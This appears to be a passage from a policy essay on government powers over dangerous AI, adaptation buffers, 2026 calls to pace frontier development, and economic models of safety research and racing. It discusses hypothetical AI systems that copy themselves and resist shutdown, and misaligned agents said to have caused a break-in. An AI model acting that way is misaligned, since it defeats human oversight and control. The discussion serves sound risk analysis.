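While a developer holds every copy of a model, a government with the right powers can order the developer to stop, limit or delete it. The government can also demand the developer's records, and fines or lawsuits can make the developer more careful next time. The claim that law comes too late is then wrong, provided someone notices the danger before the system does irreversible harm.

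A government cannot recall copied weights, but it can still order websites to stop hosting the model and cloud companies to stop running it. If the model is too large for a home computer, this would stop many people from using it. The government can also prosecute people who use copies to commit crimes. Determined criminals and foreign governments could evade these measures, so protecting likely targets matters more. Hugging Face stopped the July attack without any control over OpenAI's models. Governments could give hospitals and power companies the help that Narayanan and Kapoor propose, and could also require developers to warn software makers of flaws before publishing a model that can exploit them.

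The hardest case is a system that runs on computers its developer does not control, copies itself and resists attempts to stop it. A fine or court order against the system itself would have no effect, but governments can still command the people who operate the machines it needs. They could order data centres to cut the power and telephone companies to block its traffic. In the United States, the Communications Act already lets the president close communications facilities during a war or threat of war, though lawyers might dispute whether a runaway AI system qualifies. Such orders would also disrupt hospitals, banks and emergency services, and they would not bind data centres abroad. If the system could already kill most people, law would offer little protection.

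Most of the useful measures take too long to create during an emergency:

| Measure | What governments must do beforehand |
|---|---|
| Emergency orders | Pass the law, name the official in charge and decide how companies can appeal |
| Shutdown by the developer | Require working halt systems and monitoring, and test both |
| Incident reporting | Set short deadlines, protect whistleblowers and require companies to keep records |
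| Insurance and punitive damages | Adopt the rules before companies decide how much to spend on safety |
| Action against copies | Arrange contacts with cloud companies and foreign governments |
| Protection of likely targets | Fund repairs, backups and staff training, which can take years |
| Disconnecting data centres and networks | Decide which services must keep running, and practise |

Governments can sue after the harm, and they can prosecute under existing laws. But if publishing a dangerous model is legal today, Congress cannot make it a crime next year and punish someone for publishing it earlier, because the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

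## Is it worth delaying a dangerous system that cannot be prevented?

A law that cannot stop a determined builder may still slow one down. The earlier worked example assigned no value to this delay, which is reasonable only if people waste the time. They could instead learn how to make the system safe before anyone builds it. And once the leading developers have a dangerous capability, everyone else could prepare defences before it spreads.

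### The time before a capability spreads

The first developer to reach a new capability has usually spent far more than most others can afford. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how this advantage wears off. A model's performance p depends on the money i that its developer spends on training:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h is the number of operations the money buys, and f_a is the performance developers can get from those operations. Both rise over time as chips get cheaper and methods improve. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

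As costs fall, poorer developers can reach a level of capability that only the richest could once afford, but the richest can also reach new levels. The biggest spenders therefore tend to discover dangerous capabilities first, and others get them later. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls this interval an "adaptation buffer".

Toner argues that governments cannot keep any given level of AI capability scarce for long. She imagines nuclear bombs that need less uranium every year. At first inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. She accepts some delay in publishing models, but mainly to gain time for defences. The defences she suggests, such as stockpiles of protective equipment, are examples of what Narayanan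 and Kapoor call resilience. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) adds that limits on models block good uses along with harmful ones and work less well as more developers appear.

Epoch AI's measurements put the buffer at about four to seven months now. If hospitals need eight months to replace vulnerable software and the buffer is five months, attackers have three months to exploit it. Developers could close that gap by publishing their weights three months later, provided the hospitals started work on the first day. If the hospitals did nothing until attackers had the model, later publication would only postpone the same eight months of exposure.

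Slowing the leading companies does not lengthen the buffer for a capability they already have, and it could shorten later buffers. Pilz and colleagues warn that the leaders' advantage may shrink if they put safety ahead of new capabilities. To lengthen the buffer, developers have to keep weights private for longer, or testers have to spot a coming capability sooner.

Defences do not work against every danger. Biotechnology may favour attackers so strongly that even a better model cannot protect people. Toner does not apply her argument to AI systems that escape human control, because people have long adapted to criminals with new tools but have no experience with machines more capable than themselves. For that danger, most of the useful work must be done before anyone builds the system.

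### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They said that their companies might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to control the results, and that competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

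The signatories disagreed about what should follow. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but he signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, quotes Altman as saying that developers may have to slow down so that society has time "to harden" around new capabilities.

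In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) asked the industry to slow down now. Amodei thinks the pause some people proposed in 2023 made little sense, because nobody could have used the time well. Models could not yet act coherently as agents or deceive much, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. He believes an extra year or two of alignment research, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

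He changed his mind because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, as models increasingly help to build their successors, and because of the break-in at Hugging Face. His worry, which he does not present as a calculation, is that within 6 to 12 months, agents as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could take over computers across the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

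Amodei proposes three steps, none of which would halt training. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to what its own staff have, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would help them, because some forms of coordination may be illegal. Finally, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments.

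Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. That step is the easiest for a company to take alone, and the other two depend on it, because no company will trust a rival's promise to slow down without a way to check it. But evaluators can reassure the public only if they can report what they find, and METR could not fully do that in October.

Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment to independent evaluators, and Elon Musk also backed Amodei (Day, *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown*, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details needed work. Nobody knows whether competition authorities would let companies coordinate their pace (Hindustan Times, *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*). Nvidia's Jensen Huang took the opposite view and advised developers to "run as fast as you can" (Slashdot, *Anthropic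 Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development*, 2026).

Other critics thought Amodei asked for too little or was the wrong person to be asking. The Tribune's *Direction is correct* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a pause and a ban on superintelligence, while Rishi Sunak, a former British prime minister who advises Anthropic, said the pace was too important to leave to the companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares. A slowdown could keep the leading company ahead. That is a good reason for governments to set the limits, but it has little bearing on whether a slowdown would make AI safer.

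The third step met immediate resistance. President Trump rejected a slowdown. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

### How could a government slow development?

A week after the July statement, the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, published four options for the United States in *How to pace the US frontier*.

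| Option | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their compute to serve outside customers | They could store up data and ideas for later training |
| Minimum shares of compute | 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | Most of the extra time comes early, when models are less dangerous |
| Older models for AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may help | Auditors must be able to recognise AI research |
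| Cap on risk | Each company may cause at most a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month | Companies or a hostile government could influence the assessors |

Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable. The rule requiring companies to publish their safety research is a clever response to this problem, because a company that used compute meant for safety research to improve its models would share the benefit with its competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out of their safety experiments, which would make the research less useful.

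A cap of 1% a month is very loose. The group notes that American aviation rules allow about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. It chose 1% because it thinks a much lower cap might be unachievable.

Its members would start pacing aggressively once AI can fully automate software engineering, which their median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether to pace aggressively now, but all want to try moderate versions immediately.

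### How much safety research would be enough?

A slowdown has to be long enough for researchers to reduce the risk but short enough to keep a rival from catching up. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculated when a government can promise both. In his model a laboratory divides its compute between customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. The risk of losing control of AI for good is:

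λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

λ is the monthly rate at which the catastrophe would arrive, and F is the capability of the best model. The function h measures the danger of having such a model in use, and k the danger of each advance to a stronger one. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding about 0.69 to it halves the risk.

Gan considers the period between AI that can fully automate software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. His calculation runs as follows:

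1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's danger in use would be about 57 times the cap. The cap is a rate of about 1.6% a month for each of three companies.
2. Researchers must therefore halve the risk about 5.8 times, because 2^5.8 is about 57.
3. If the laboratory spends all its compute on safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the task takes at least 17.2 months.
4. At full speed, development would take 18 months. The AI Futures Project estimates that a rival would need about 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped, so the government has at most 30 months.

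The task fits into 30 months only if safety research is at least 57% (17.2/30) as productive as Gan assumes. Below that, no policy can keep both promises. At half the assumed productivity, for example, the task would take more than 34 months.

Even 57% may be too little, because a laboratory that spends everything on safety research makes no progress on its model. Gan's solution is for the laboratory to spend all its compute on safety research for a year before developing its model. Compute doubles every six months in his scenario, so by then the laboratory has four times as much. It can develop its model at the original speed with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and spend the rest on more safety research.

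Both promises hold under this policy if safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes. At that level, the chance of catastrophe over the whole period is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in the fitted benchmark. But customers get nothing for 30 months, and over five years they lose 13% of the value of the services they would have had. Few companies could survive that long without sales, so a government would probably have to pay them. If the government could be sure that safety research was as productive as Gan assumes, 7.5 months of it at the start would be enough. Customers would then lose only 4.1%, and the chance of catastrophe would again be about 8%.

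The chance of catastrophe over the 30 months is 8% because the risk stays well below the cap for most of that time. The cap alone guarantees only that the chance is no higher than about 77%, which is what it would be if the risk stayed at the cap throughout.

All of these percentages are based on judgement rather than measurement. The 18 months, the 75% and the 12-month deadline come from the AI Futures Project, which offered its risk figures only as an example. The group also guessed that careful regulation could cut the risk from 75% to 40%, and Gan chose the productivity of safety research to match that guess. Nobody has measured how much a month of such research reduces the chance of a catastrophe, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objections to estimates of extinction risk apply here too. A lower starting risk would not change the 57% or the 69%, because Gan would lower the cap to match.

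The model also reduces the rival's pursuit to a fixed deadline, so the rival never speeds up, slows down or copies the leader's safety methods.

### What changes when rivals respond?

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that watch each other. Both advance at the same speed until they stop, and a company that stops cannot start again. Each earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. The chance of disaster depends only on the more advanced company's technology. Because the risk comes from developing technology, a company can keep selling what it has already built without adding to it. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. The model leaves out safety research.

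If each company sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends no later than the point where:

D log π(t, t) = λ(t)

The left side is the rate at which a company's profit would grow if it continued while an equally advanced rival stood still. The right side is the rate at which disaster would arrive. If profits would grow by 3% a month, the companies may continue while the risk is 2% a month, but they will stop by the time it reaches 3%. At that point a company can stop because it knows its rival will see it stop and do the same. The race also goes at least as far as a company without a rival would go.

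Even so, the companies may stop far too late for everyone else. They consider only the profits they would lose in a disaster, while the public could lose much more.

The outcome gets worse if the companies are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. If they learn very slowly, both may keep going until disaster strikes, because neither expects that stopping would lead the other to stop in time. If they learn faster, they eventually stop, but each would rather stop second, so they usually go further than they would if they saw each other's decisions immediately.

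The outcome also depends on how strongly each company suspects that the other will never stop. If the suspicion is strong enough, both race until disaster. If it is weak, two companies that are in fact willing to stop will very probably do so. In between, either outcome is possible, and better monitoring can at first make things worse by tempting each company to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

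In January 2026 Hassabis said he would probably support a pause if every competitor joined, and Amodei agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce it. Fudenberg and Koh's result suggests that evaluators inside each company could help if they report quickly and the companies believe them. But their model is much simpler than the real race. Real companies can slow down and start again, and nobody knows the risk as precisely as the companies in the model do.

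### What delay can cost

Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, so a slowdown that delayed those cures would lead to more deaths. Suppose the cures would save ten million lives a year. A one-year delay would then be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that killed all eight billion people by an eighth of a percentage point. If the catastrophe would kill 100 million people, the delay would have to lower its chance by ten percentage points. The case for a slowdown therefore depends heavily on how many people the catastrophe would kill.

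A careful developer that waits may also let a careless one go first. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careful company's system has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe if the company builds it now and a 20% chance after a year of safety research, while a careless rival's system has a 60% chance. If q is the probability that the rival gets there first because the careful company waited, the risk after waiting is:

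0.2 × (1 − q) + 0.6 × q

Waiting is better as long as q is below one half. The AI Futures Project replies that the United States could speed up again if China came close to overtaking it. That works only if American officials can see how close China is. The group also argues that a pause would give American companies time to protect their models from theft. Falling training costs weaken the case for a long pause by one country, because more builders can reach the same capability each year.

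The time gained by a delay can also be wasted. Companies might spend it on sales, and governments might fail to prepare. Meanwhile chips accumulate, and a company that resumes training with several times as much compute may advance faster than before. The AI Futures Project sees this as a particular danger of international agreements, which could last for years and then collapse.

### When does delay reduce the risk?

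Gan gives a simple test for a short pause. It assumes that the laboratory afterwards continues exactly as it would have done, and it ignores rivals and lost benefits. For each month of pause, the total risk falls by about:

m × A − w

In this formula, m is the share of later risk that a month of safety research removes, A is the total risk still ahead, and w is the risk from running the current model for another month. At the start of his scenario, m × A − w is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117, so a pause helps. (On this scale, a total of 1.386 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe.) By month 16 the result is negative, because the current model is itself dangerous and little development remains for new knowledge to make safer.

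The AI Futures Project, by contrast, considers extra time most valuable late in the process, when more capable models can help with safety research. Gan finds that this can justify waiting to start a pause if early research also loses value as models change. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end, and half of early knowledge becomes useless, the best time to start a 12-month pause is about month 9.

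If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down usually makes catastrophe more likely, because dangerous models are in use for longer. In Gan's scenario, the minimum shares of compute would then raise the chance by 5.4 percentage points, and a rule that research must rely on older models would raise it by 16.8 points. A 12-month pause at the start would still lower it by 4.7 points, but only because the laboratory later rushes through the most dangerous stages with the compute it has gained. That benefit could disappear if rushing is itself dangerous.

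Delay makes no difference to the danger from an AI model that anyone can already download. For other dangers, governments can influence how much a slowdown achieves. In Gan's model, companies required to put the compute freed by a pause into safety research would gain safety knowledge about four times as fast as they would by using all their compute to serve customers.
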